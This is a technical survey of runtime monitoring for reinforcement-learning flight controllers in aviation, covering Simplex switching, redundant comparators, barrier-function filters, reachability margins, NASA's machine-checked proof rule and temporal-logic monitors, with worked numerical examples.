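# Runtime monitoring of reinforcement-learning controllers in aviation

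## Learned flight controllers and the two kinds of runtime check

Runtime monitoring means checking a controller while it operates and intervening before a bad decision does harm. In aviation, the subject has grown with interest in flight controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. This training usually produces a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands of adjustable numbers or more. Engineers cannot tell from those numbers what the network will do in a new situation, so they add a runtime monitor that checks the controller during flight and can raise an alarm or trigger a change of control. One kind of check, the envelope check, tests whether the controller's proposal would keep the aircraft inside a safety envelope, the set of states or outputs that the designers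 permit. The other, comparison, runs two or more controllers on the same job and treats disagreement as a sign that one has failed.

### How a flight controller learns

Conventional autopilots fly aircraft very well within limits. An engineer tunes a set of control gains for each of many flight conditions, and the flight computer interpolates between the sets as conditions change. Neumark (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, explains that the gains suit the aircraft as it was at tuning, so performance falls once ice or a damaged control surface changes how the aircraft responds. Engineers can't tune in advance for every kind of damage, and part of the appeal of learned controllers is the hope that they will cope better.

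The state describes the aircraft and its surroundings, including position, speed, attitude and wind. When the controller takes an action, the state changes, and a formula written by the engineers gives a numerical reward. The policy is the function that turns what the controller observes into an action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total of future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is just below 1 so that distant rewards count for less. Because no one supplies the correct action, the program has to discover good actions by trying them (*An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

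In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko trained a policy to steer a small military drone into another aircraft. The policy observes 38 numbers, including the drone's airspeed, its rotation rates and an estimate of the target's location from a nose camera. It receives three such snapshots, half a second apart, and outputs throttle, aileron, elevator and rudder commands fifty times a second. The reward increases as the drone gets closer to the target, with a large bonus for an early interception and a smaller one for keeping the target centred in the camera. Fast rotation, jerky commands and a high angle of attack, which can stall the wing, reduce the reward. The researchers also raised the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999, which at fifty steps a second extends the policy's effective planning horizon from roughly 2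 seconds to roughly 20.

Van Hamersveld and colleagues weighted the stall penalty so that it could exceed the reward for the progress gained by approaching a stall. This discourages stalling during training, but nothing in the finished network prevents it, so the reward does not guarantee safety.

Almost all of this trial and error happens in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (Sayyed and Konar, 2026) used 6,000 simulated episodes to teach a policy to recover a model of the F-18 fighter from a spin. The reward first penalised rotation and then favoured steady flight. Simulators simplify real flight, though. Van Hamersveld and colleagues, for example, chose not to model flight beyond the stall and represented the target as a moving point. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning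 for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) started with a simulator based on wind-tunnel data and repeatedly corrected it using observations from flight.

Engineers usually freeze the policy before flight, so the network that flies is the one they tested on the ground. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, describe a controller that learned in flight aboard a Cessna Citation II business jet. It began each trial with no model of the aircraft and no earlier training. In the first trials, the researchers let it learn in the air, then fixed its parameters for the manoeuvre being evaluated. In later trials, it kept learning throughout. A controller that keeps learning may have changed since anyone last examined it, so the safety case has to rely more on a monitor.

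### Three levels of output

*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (2022) covers uses from crew scheduling and aircraft routing to collision avoidance and flight control. The relevant output for monitoring is the intermediate one, which the learned controller proposes before the aircraft carries it out, and it comes at three levels.

At the lowest level, the policy commands control surfaces directly, as on the interceptor drone, or commands the aircraft's pitch or roll rate. At the next level, it plans a trajectory, such as a string of waypoints that takes an unmanned aircraft around a no-fly zone. At the highest level, it gives avoidance advice, such as "turn left" or "climb". *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) describes a policy of this last type. The policy must choose a manoeuvre using imperfect sensor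 data on the intruding aircraft's position, and it receives a negative reward for a near mid-air collision.

What a monitor can usefully check depends on the level at which the controller operates. The same elevator deflection may be harmless at one speed and break the aircraft at another, so a monitor checking elevator commands needs a model of how the aircraft responds. At fifty commands a second, it has 20 milliseconds to check each one. A monitor can compare a trajectory with a terrain map before the aircraft flies any of it. Collision-avoidance advice comes from a short list, but whether "turn left" is safe depends on what the other aircraft does next. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a nested design for an unmanned aircraft with a monitor at each layer. The innermost monitor protects stability, the next checks guidance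 commands, the third checks that waypoints are safe, and the fourth monitors the allocation of mission tasks.

### Why testing alone falls short

Engineers can and do test frozen policies, but the level of safety required of large aircraft is hard to show by testing. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for transport aeroplanes, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The probability of each such condition should be on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, and no single failure may cause such a condition.

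In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate such a number. They assumed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. On average, one unit on test would take 1,141,550 years to fail, and ten thousand units running together would take 114 years to produce a single failure, which is little data for estimating a rate. The certification figure is stated per hour, which makes it ten times less demanding, but one aircraft would still have to fly for about 114,000 years, on average, to show a failure.

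Repairing faults as they appear does not make the method practical. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which programmers had removed bugs one at a time, fitted a trend for each of six programs, and extrapolated it to the required reliability. On these trends, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Simulation tests a policy only under the conditions the simulator models. A thousand copies of a simulator, each running at a thousand times real speed, would get through ten billion hours in about fourteen months, but if the model omits flight beyond the stall, none of those hours will show how the policy behaves there. The failures that matter at 10⁻⁹ are disproportionately likely to come from something the modellers left out. The Federal Aviation Administration accepts that exhaustive testing may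 be impossible or impractical for complex systems, and it allows manufacturers to rely on disciplined development processes to limit design errors.

### The Simplex architecture

In runtime assurance, engineers instead leave the learned controller unproven and limit what it can do. The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), its inventors meant it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems, and others have since adopted it for neural networks.

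Each control cycle runs in the same order:

1. Sensors report the aircraft's state.
2. The learned controller computes its output, and a backup controller, simpler and trusted, computes its own.
3. The monitor examines the state, the learned controller's output, or both, and predicts whether the aircraft is about to go somewhere unsafe.
4. A switch passes the learned output through unaltered if the monitor accepts it, and the backup's output if not.

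The prediction in step 3 is the hard part, because an aircraft can still be inside the safety envelope when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can't brake in time. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup controller before the aircraft leaves the recoverable set, the states from which that controller can still keep it inside the envelope. Computing this set is a mathematical problem with its own literature.

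The backup does not have to be able to do the learned controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference in ability as fundamental to Simplex. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter supervises a human pilot in the same way, and its one manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5g. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) gave a six-rotor drone a backup that cuts the thrust and opens a parachute.

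Designs differ in whether and when they return control. Control does not return after the parachute is deployed. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the path ahead is clear of the ground, while other systems return control as soon as the alarm condition ends. Returning control this early can make the aircraft switch repeatedly between two controllers, which Nesti and colleagues warn can itself cause instability. Some designs avoid an abrupt switch by using a filter that alters the command only as much as safety requires. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of such a filter on an F-16, with a human pilot supplying the commands.

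In all these arrangements, the safety argument depends on the monitor, the switch, the backup and the sensors they rely on, not on what is inside the learned controller. Engineers can therefore retrain the policy without verifying the safety mechanism again. Nesti and colleagues run the neural network in one isolated part of a chip and keep sensing, actuation and the monitor in another, so that a crash or a late answer on the network's side cannot disable the rest. This isolation does not protect against bad sensor data. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a failed navigation unit must not lead Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, which is why the system stays inactive if a supporting subsystem has failed.

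### Redundant controllers and the comparator

Redundancy is an older practice in aviation. *AMJ 25.1309*, an earlier European guidance text, lists redundant or backup systems among the basic techniques of fail-safe design and gives flight control systems as an example. In the basic arrangement, two or more controllers simultaneously compute an output for the same task. A comparator measures the difference between their outputs, for example in degrees of elevator, and reports a disagreement when it exceeds a threshold. A disagreement between two controllers shows that something is wrong but not which controller is at fault. With three, a voter can select the majority or middle value so that the system keeps operating.

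The controllers may share sensors or have their own. If they share sensors, any difference in output must come from the controllers, but a bad airspeed reading affects them all equally, so the comparator doesn't detect it. Separate sensors avoid this problem, but their readings differ slightly even when everything works. The controllers' outputs then differ slightly too, so the designers have to set a wider threshold.

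If three copies of a frozen policy ran side by side, a comparator would catch only hardware faults, because identical networks given identical inputs produce identical outputs, including the same mistakes. To catch errors of learning, the controllers have to differ, either because they were trained separately or because one of them is a conventional design. The weak point of this approach is that different controllers may still fail at the same moment, which engineers call a common-cause failure. *GURU* (2026), drawing on experience with digital control in nuclear plants, identifies faults shared by every identical copy of a program as the dominant concern of this type.

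An envelope check needs a definition of "safe" but works with only one controller aboard. For example, a monitor given a minimum height and a terrain map can reject a dive. A comparator checks two controllers against each other and needs no definition of "safe". It can therefore flag faults that its designers did not anticipate, but it will pass a dive into a hillside if both controllers command it. The two checks are easy to combine, since a comparator's alarm can trigger a Simplex switch.

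### False interventions and missed failures

Either check can make two kinds of error. A false intervention (Type I error) is an alarm or takeover when the learned controller's output was safe. A missed failure (Type II error) is an unsafe output that the check lets through.

Envelope checks intervene unnecessarily when designers define the recoverable set too cautiously. They miss failures when the underlying model is wrong or the envelope omits a hazard, such as an unmapped mast. Comparison checks raise false alarms when controllers disagree but their choices are all safe, as can happen when an intruder is dead ahead and one policy advises turning left while the other advises turning right. They miss failures when the controllers make the same mistake.

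Tightening a monitor generally reduces missed dangers but increases unnecessary interventions. Lazarus and colleagues made this trade-off explicit by training the switch itself with reinforcement learning. They set a penalty of 1 point for letting the drone leave the envelope and an adjustable penalty, α, for deploying the parachute. A larger α makes the switch deploy the parachute less readily. They used a simple linear function for the switch because a neural network would have brought back the verification problem that the switch was meant to solve.

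False interventions can undo the protection a monitor provides. In a study of Auto GCAS that Hobbs and colleagues cite, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Auto GCAS's developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They asked pilots to dive at the ground and recover when they felt they had to, and concluded that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment. Even a very low rate of false interventions matters. A policy that issues fifty commands a second makes 180,000 decisions an hour, so a monitor that wrongly rejected one in a million would interrupt the flight about every five and a half hours.

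### Monitoring the inputs

Envelope checks and comparisons test what the controller proposes or where the aircraft is heading. Other monitors check the controller's inputs. Designers declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which the learned component is fit to operate, and the monitor raises an alarm when the aircraft leaves it. The interceptor drone's training episodes ended above 1,000 metres, so a ceiling at that height would be a natural limit. Nesti and colleagues mention subtler methods, which estimate the network's uncertainty or test whether an input resembles the training data, but they left these out of their system.

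The interceptor's policy might still fly well at 1,100 metres, so an input alarm is not evidence of a bad output. A policy can also err on familiar inputs, even in the middle of its domain. Methods based on uncertainty have the further weakness, noted in *GURU*, that their estimates get worse as conditions drift away from the training data, which is when an independent check is most needed.

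## What can be proved about keeping flight commands inside a safety envelope

A proof about an envelope check shows that if the aircraft starts in a suitable state and the monitor applies a certain rule at every control step, the aircraft never leaves the safety envelope, whatever the learned controller commands. The proof does not depend on the policy, so it applies equally to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning and to a human pilot. It relies on a model of the aircraft, a limit on disturbances such as gusts, an estimate of the current state and a working backup controller. Most of the practical doubt concerns these four assumptions, because the mathematics connecting them is fairly short.

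### Permitted states and recoverable states

Let x be the aircraft's state, the list of numbers (height, speed and so on) that the model tracks. Designers describe the safety envelope E with functions φᵢ that are zero or positive when a requirement holds:

E = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i}

In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a wingman must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft, so φ is the distance between the two aircraft minus 30 metres.

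The same notation gives an exact definition of the recoverable set, R. Let x_b(t) be the state the aircraft reaches after flying the backup for t seconds from x. Then

R = {x : x_b(t) is in E for all t ≥ 0}

A set is invariant under a controller if an aircraft that starts in the set and flies that controller stays in it forever. R is invariant under the backup, because if the backup can recover safely from one state, it can also do so from every later state along that recovery. E usually isn't invariant under any controller, since engines and control surfaces have limits. R is larger if the backup can turn as well as climb, because it can then rescue the aircraft from more states. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the largest invariant set that any achievable controller could produce.

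### Checking one step ahead

The example of the car and the wall showed that checking that the present state is in E is not enough. Checking that it is in R is also not enough, because the next command could carry the aircraft out of R before the monitor's next check. The backup would then take over in a state from which it can't recover the aircraft.

The monitor therefore predicts the state after the proposed command u has acted for one control step. If the model F gives the next state as F(x, u), the switching condition is:

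- if F(x, u) is in R, apply u;
- otherwise, apply the backup's command.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the aircraft is in R now. If the monitor accepts the command, the next state is in R because the monitor has checked that it is. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup controller flies the aircraft, and the next state is in R because R is invariant under the backup. The next step therefore also begins in R, and all of R lies inside E.

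Engineers can calculate R before flight and store it as a formula or map, which makes the check very fast. But the calculation becomes intractable as the number of state variables grows, and the methods that remain practical may find a region much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup during flight, starting from the predicted state. No simulation can run forever, so the monitor checks that the recovery stays in E for a fixed time and ends in a small set that engineers already know to be invariant. A multirotor drone can end its recovery in a hover, while a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop, might end in a circle that it can fly indefinitely.

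Simulation computes the recovery only at sampled instants, so the aircraft could leave E between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues consider the approximation good enough for most practical purposes, and engineers can prevent such departures with finer sampling or a tighter envelope. They also point out that this kind of monitor doesn't need a backup that always finds a recovery. If the backup fails to find a new one, the monitor rejects the proposed command and the aircraft flies the last recovery that passed the check. Even a neural network could propose the recoveries, as long as the check is sound.

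### A pull-up above a 150-metre floor

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 50 m/s and must stay above 150 metres. The backup is a pull-up with a net upward acceleration of 9.8 m/s². Detection and response take one second, during which the aircraft keeps descending at 50 m/s.

The aircraft loses 50 metres in that second. Stopping the descent then takes v²/2a = 50²/(2 × 9.8), or about 128 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch by 150 + 50 + 128 = 328 metres. For any descent rate v, a height z is recoverable if

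z ≥ 150 + v + v²/19.6

Because of the squared term, doubling the descent rate to 100 m/s raises the switching height to 760 metres.

Suppose the aircraft is at 330 metres, and the learned controller pushes the nose down so that the descent rate grows by 5 m/s every second. The monitor checks fifty commands a second. The first command would leave the aircraft at 329.0 metres, descending at 50.1 m/s. The formula requires 328.2 metres, so the monitor accepts the command. The next command would leave the aircraft at 328.0 metres, descending at 50.2 m/s. The formula now requires 328.8 metres, so the monitor rejects the command and calls the backup while the aircraft is still 0.8 metres above the height required at its current descent rate. A monitor that tested only the present state would have accepted the second command.

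The calculation is sensitive to errors in the model. If the true net acceleration is 20% lower, at 7.84 m/s², the aircraft needs 159 metres to stop descending, and the monitor should switch at 359 metres. If it switches at 328 metres instead, the aircraft will sink to about 119 metres, 31 metres below the floor.

A 20% loss of lift reduces net upward acceleration by more than 20%. A net upward acceleration of 9.8 m/s² requires lift equal to twice the aircraft's weight. If ice on the wings reduces that lift by 20%, the net acceleration falls by 40%, to about 5.9 m/s², because the aircraft's weight is unchanged. The correct switching height is then 413 metres.

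### Filtering a command

A filter, the alternative to switching, applies the permitted command closest to the one proposed. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters based on a control barrier function, a function h(x) that is positive inside an invariant set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. h can fall quickly far inside the set but not at all at the boundary, so the aircraft can't cross it.

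To turn this into a limit on commands, engineers write the aircraft's motion as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f is the motion without any command and g is the effect of the command. At every step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

- minimise ‖u − u_des‖², the squared distance from the proposed command u_des;
- subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0, with u within the limits of the controls.

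The left side of the constraint is ḣ + α(h), written to show the command u explicitly. Because u enters the constraint linearly, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably.

In the pull-up example, without the one-second delay, a suitable barrier function is h = z − 150 − v²/19.6, the height to spare after a full pull-up. If α(h) = 0.5h and u is the net upward acceleration, the constraint reduces to

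u ≥ 9.8 × (1 − 0.5h/v)

At 50 m/s with 100 metres to spare, u must be at least zero, so the descent may continue but not speed up. With 50 metres to spare, u must be at least 4.9 m/s². The filter would raise a command of 2 m/s² from the learned controller to 4.9 but leave a command of 6 unchanged. With no metres to spare, the filter requires the full 9.8 m/s². Replacing 0.5h with 2h would let the aircraft descend further before the filter intervened, but the intervention would be more abrupt.

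The theorem guarantees that the set where h ≥ 0 is invariant, whatever the learned controller proposes, provided that some available command satisfies the constraint at every state in the set. Meeting this condition is the hard part of the design. The obvious choice, h = z − 150, fails because its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the command, so the constraint gives the filter no way to choose between commands. If h relies on an optimistic estimate of the pull-up and the aircraft can reach only 7.84 m/s², the optimisation problem has no solution near the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for such cases, so a filter does not always remove the need for one. The theorem also assumes that the filter acts continuously, whereas a flight computer holds each command for a whole control step, so the design needs some extra margin.

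If designers can't find a good formula for h, they can build the constraint from a simulated recovery, as with switching. This adds computation, because the filter must calculate how a small change in the present command would alter every later point of that recovery. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) proposes a closed-form solution for these backup control barrier functions, which replaces a numerical search with a formula.

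Researchers disagree about whether filters eliminate chatter, the rapid alternation between two commands that can wear out actuators. Hobbs and colleagues say they do. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists chatter among the defects of filters, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. The two claims probably concern different conditions. A filter's output changes smoothly when its inputs do, but noise in the state estimate makes those inputs fluctuate.

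Hobbs and colleagues tested two switching monitors and two filters on the same simple problem, a vehicle accelerating towards a wall. All four kept the vehicle within similar regions, though the filters were slightly more cautious because of the α term. The problem has only two state variables, so the results are of little use for estimating how much performance a full aircraft would lose. Simulation trials would be needed to measure that.

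### Allowing for gusts

So far the model has predicted one future for each command. To allow for wind and modest model errors, engineers add a disturbance w and assume only that it stays within a known set W:

ẋ = f(x) + g₁(x)u + g₂(x)w

A filter must then satisfy its constraint for every w in W. If W is a shape with flat sides, such as a box, the filter only needs to check the corners. A switching monitor must replace the single simulated recovery with a reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft could reach under some permitted disturbance. It accepts the learned controller's command only if the whole set stays inside the envelope and ends in the invariant set. This calculation is called online reachability.

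Suppose a downdraft can add up to 1 m/s² of downward acceleration in the pull-up example. In the worst case, the aircraft drops 50.5 metres during the one-second delay and is then descending at 51 m/s. It can now slow its descent at only 8.8 m/s², so it needs another 148 metres to stop descending. The switching height rises from 328 to 348 metres, and the aircraft loses the use of those 20 metres even on calm days.

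An exact reachable set is rarely available, so monitors compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a fast method, applicable to a broad class of systems, that encloses the reachable set in a box. It runs one simulation with twice as many variables as the model, so a twelve-variable aircraft model would need a simulation with 24 variables. A box fits a curved set loosely, and the excess grows when each step starts from the previous step's box. A looser set makes the monitor intervene earlier. Jäger and colleagues report that the tighter methods for nonlinear systems are usually too slow to run during operation, so engineers run them beforehand. If an online calculation misses its deadline, the monitor cannot prove that the proposed command is safe and has to reject it.

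### What happens when an assumption is false

The table gives the consequences for the pull-up example. In each row, the monitor assumes that everything is normal and switches when the altimeter shows 328 metres.

| What is wrong | Altimeter reading at which the monitor should switch | Lowest true height if it switches at 328 m |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 328 m | 150 m |
| Net acceleration 20% too low | 359 m | 119 m |
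| Lift 20% too low | 413 m | 65 m |
| Steady downward disturbance of 1 m/s² | 348 m | 130 m |
| Altimeter reads 40 m too high | 368 m | 110 m |
| Backup responds one second late | 378 m | 100 m |
| Backup does not respond | none | the ground, after about 6.6 s |

Designers can cover the first five faults with a wider margin if they know how large the error can be, but this causes more false interventions. If the error exceeds the assumed limit, the theorem gives no guarantee, although the aircraft may still recover by luck or because other parts of the design are conservative.

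A disturbance w, such as a gust, changes how the aircraft moves, but the theorems above still assume that the monitor has the exact state x. An error in the state estimate therefore undermines the proof, because the monitor applies a correct rule to the wrong state. Hobbs and colleagues deal with sensor faults through separate integrity checks, which look for signals that have stopped arriving or values outside a reasonable range. These checks would catch a dead altimeter, but probably not one that reads 40 metres too high, because 328 metres is a reasonable height.

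### NASA's machine-checked proof rule

A hand-written proof can contain mistakes, and the switching argument is more complicated when the monitor checks the aircraft only at intervals. In 2024, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center published *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (unmanned aircraft systems). They expressed the Simplex architecture as a hybrid program, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, and proved a general safety rule in PVS, software that checks every logical step of a proof.

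The rule uses three conditions. S is the safety property, such as staying above the floor. M is the test that the aircraft must pass for the learned controller to keep flying, and the monitor applies it at least once every τ seconds. G is a condition under which the backup can take over safely. An engineer who wants to show that S always holds has to prove three things:

1. At the start, S is true, and so is M or G.
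2. From any safe state that passes M, whatever the learned controller does for up to τ seconds, S stays true, and M or G is true at the end.
3. From any state where G is true, the backup can fly for as long as it likes without violating S.

In the pull-up example, G would be the recoverable set, and M would require enough extra height to cover the descent between checks. For an aircraft descending at 50 m/s with half a second between checks, that is at least 25 metres. Slagel and colleagues proved a second rule for designs that return control to the learned controller, which requires M to hold again before the switch back.

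All three of their worked examples involve drones. In one, a drone flying along a street meets another coming straight at it and moves sideways to let it pass. The monitor must switch while the gap is still greater than

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

where D is the required separation, V the top speed of each drone and A the sideways acceleration. The square root is the time needed to move D metres sideways from rest. With a separation of 50 metres, a top speed of 20 m/s, an acceleration of 4 m/s² and half a second between checks, the monitor must switch by 270 metres. The model assumes that the oncoming drone holds its line. If it swerves to the same side, the proof no longer applies.

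Another example keeps a fixed-wing drone inside a circular area. The learned controller may fly in an inner circle. Once the drone leaves that circle, the backup turns it to face the centre and flies it back. The surrounding warning zone must be at least as wide as the distance the drone can cover in the τ seconds between checks plus twice its largest turning radius. With a top speed of 28 m/s, a turn rate of 0.5 radians per second and half a second between checks, the required width is 126 metres. The model includes no wind. A steady 10 m/s wind would carry the drone 63 metres during a half-turn, half the width of the warning zone.

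The remaining example stops one drone from running into the one ahead. Working through the proof revealed that the design is safe only if the time between checks does not exceed a certain limit. The switching distance printed in the paper seems to leave out the distance the following drone can close before the monitor's next check. With a speed difference of 10 m/s, braking of 2 m/s² and one second between checks, the printed formula adds 24 metres to the minimum separation, but the following drone can close 35 metres. PVS checks its input files, not the formulas printed in a paper, so an engineer should rederive the switching distance before using it.

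Slagel and colleagues treat the learned controller as a black box, but in each example they assume that it can't exceed a speed limit, so something outside the policy has to enforce that limit. They use the framework to prove that the switching logic is sound for the modelled drones, whatever method produced the controller. None of the examples runs a trained policy or includes errors in sensor readings. Engineers still have to show that the real aircraft matches the model and that the flight software implements the logic correctly.

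### Safe regions and learned certificates checked during operation

Recent research tries to avoid choosing between a small region calculated in advance and a large calculation in flight. Of the 2025 and 2026 work, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* applies most clearly to aircraft because it puts control barrier functions on an F-16. The two studies that published computing times used a simulated satellite and a wheeled robot.

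One approach is to train a neural network to serve as the barrier function h. Such a network, called a learned certificate, proves nothing until someone has verified that it satisfies the barrier conditions. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, found that verifying a network over every state took 50 seconds for two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for four such layers. For eight layers of sixteen neurons, it had not finished after two hours. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points along each of six variables has a trillion points, while a single flight path passes close to very few of them.

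Their monitor therefore checks the certificate only at states the craft could reach soon. At each observation, it calculates a cone of possible future states. If the cone touches the unsafe region, the monitor tests the barrier conditions along the part of the certificate's boundary that lies inside the cone. To guarantee that the certificate holds for the next h seconds, the monitor must check h + 2ε seconds ahead, where ε is the time between observations, and finish each check within ε. The theorem also assumes that the cone contains every possible future state, which again depends on the model of the craft.

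In a simulation of one satellite approaching another, the checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, against a control interval of 100 milliseconds. But the theorem requires every check to finish on time, which an average does not establish. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the checks need more computation near the edge of the certified region, where a late answer would do the most harm. The result also depended on how far ahead the monitor looked. For one faulty certificate, it warned in 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when looking 20 seconds ahead.

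Jäger and colleagues did the slow calculation in advance for a delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. They divided the possible path curvatures into narrow ranges and computed a recoverable region for each, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the backup. During the drive, the monitor looks up the regions for the curvatures just ahead and uses only the states they have in common. This gives a larger region than one that must be safe for every possible curve. Over 81,749 decisions, the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, well within the 50-millisecond control period. However, the model has only two state variables (the robot's distance from the path and its heading error), and the same calculation for an aircraft would need many more.

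They then tested the one-step switching condition by reversing the robot's steering commands. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, looking one step ahead kept the robot within its limit, and it never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. The same rule let the real robot drift up to 11.4 metres. The real robot had wheel slip and slow-responding motors, which the equations left out. Looking ten steps ahead still allowed three violations when the monitor could switch to either of two backups. Only looking fifteen steps ahead, or 0.75 seconds, kept the robot within its limit in every configuration.

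The researchers found that number by trial, so the theorem does not guarantee it for another robot or another surface. In the last test, they used twelve steps to supervise a neural network on an urban track, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path over three runs. The network had learned by imitating a human driver, not by reinforcement learning.

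## Formal checking of trajectories and collision-avoidance advice

If the controller outputs a planned trajectory, the monitor can test several seconds of flight in advance. The monitor can test less when the output is advice such as "turn left", because the advice doesn't determine the path the aircraft will follow. For the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, however, engineers can compare a neural network's advice with a reference table, entry by entry.

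### From a plan to a band of possible positions

To check a planned trajectory, the monitor:

1. predicts the aircraft's position at a series of future times;
2. predicts the positions of other aircraft at the same times;
3. widens each prediction by a margin for wind, navigation error and model error;
4. tests the widened positions against the limits on separation, terrain, geofence (the boundary of the permitted airspace) and aircraft performance;
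5. accepts the plan if it passes every test at every time, and otherwise calls the backup controller.

The margins take too long to calculate in flight. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing most of the calculation beforehand. For each narrow range of speed and acceleration, a program would calculate every displacement the aircraft could reach over the next 5 to 20 seconds and store the limits in a table. In flight, the monitor would look up the row for the current speed and acceleration and add the stored limits to the current position.

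Suppose a row covers speeds of 19 to 21 m/s, and the aircraft can speed up or slow down by at most 2 m/s². In 10 seconds it travels at least 19 × 10 − 100 = 90 metres and at most 21 × 10 + 100 = 310 metres. With a navigation error of up to 10 metres, the monitor must assume the aircraft could be anywhere from 80 to 320 metres ahead. A geofence 350 metres ahead passes the test with 30 metres to spare, but one at 300 metres fails, even though an aircraft that held 20 m/s would have covered only 200. At 20 seconds the far limit is 830 metres, so a monitor that predicts far ahead rejects almost everything. A monitor that has the whole plan can use a narrower band, the planned path plus the largest tracking error, but it then relies on the aircraft following the plan.

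Baheri and colleagues propose a monitor but report no trials of it. The proposal covers fixed obstacles, geofences and traffic under the operator's control, but not intruders that no one can control or predict.

For such intruders, a common method is to assume that both aircraft hold their present velocities. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, work through a rule of this kind for staying "well clear" of other traffic. If s is the intruder's horizontal position relative to the aircraft and v its relative velocity, the time to the closest approach and the distance at that moment are

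t = −(s·v)/(v·v) and d = |s + tv|

The horizontal part of the rule fails if the aircraft are already within a distance D of each other, or if d ≤ D and t lies between zero and a time limit T. The vertical part is a similar test of the height difference and the time until the aircraft are at the same height. The monitor raises an alarm when both parts fail.

If two aircraft at the same height are 6,000 metres apart along the line of flight and 1,300 metres apart sideways, and are closing at 150 m/s, they will be closest in 40 seconds, at 1,300 metres. With D at 1,200 metres, the rule never raises an alarm. But an error of 5 m/s in the sideways velocity becomes 200 metres over 40 seconds, so the true miss distance could be about 1,100 metres. A monitor that allows for this error needs D to be 1,400 metres, and will then sometimes raise an alarm for traffic that would have passed at a safe distance.

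The terrain test compares the lowest height the aircraft could have at each point with the highest ground inside the horizontal margin. The performance test catches plans that look clear on the map but the aircraft can't fly. At 50 m/s and 30 degrees of bank, an aircraft turns with a radius of about 440 metres. If the plan calls for a radius of 300 metres, the aircraft will swing wide of the path that the monitor approved. The plan must also end in the recoverable set, because otherwise a path that stops one second short of a hillside would pass.

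### Writing the rule in a monitoring language

Engineers can program these tests by hand, but rules about time are easy to get wrong. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, recommend writing them in a formal language from which a program generates the monitor. One of their examples comes from R2U2, a monitoring framework first designed for NASA's Swift, an electric unmanned aircraft with a 13-foot wingspan. In words, the rule is that after a takeoff command the aircraft must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds. In symbols:

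□((cmd = takeoff) → ◇[0,40](alt ≥ 600))

The box □ means "at every time", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond ◇[0,40] means "at some time in the next 40 seconds". Without the time limit, no monitor could report a violation, because the aircraft might still climb later.

Checking the rule against the actual flight may not reveal a failed climb until the 40 seconds are up, whereas checking it against a predicted trajectory gives an answer before takeoff. Baheri and colleagues propose a related language, signal temporal logic, which also measures how close the trajectory comes to breaking a rule. For the geofence at 350 metres, that measure would be the 30-metre margin.

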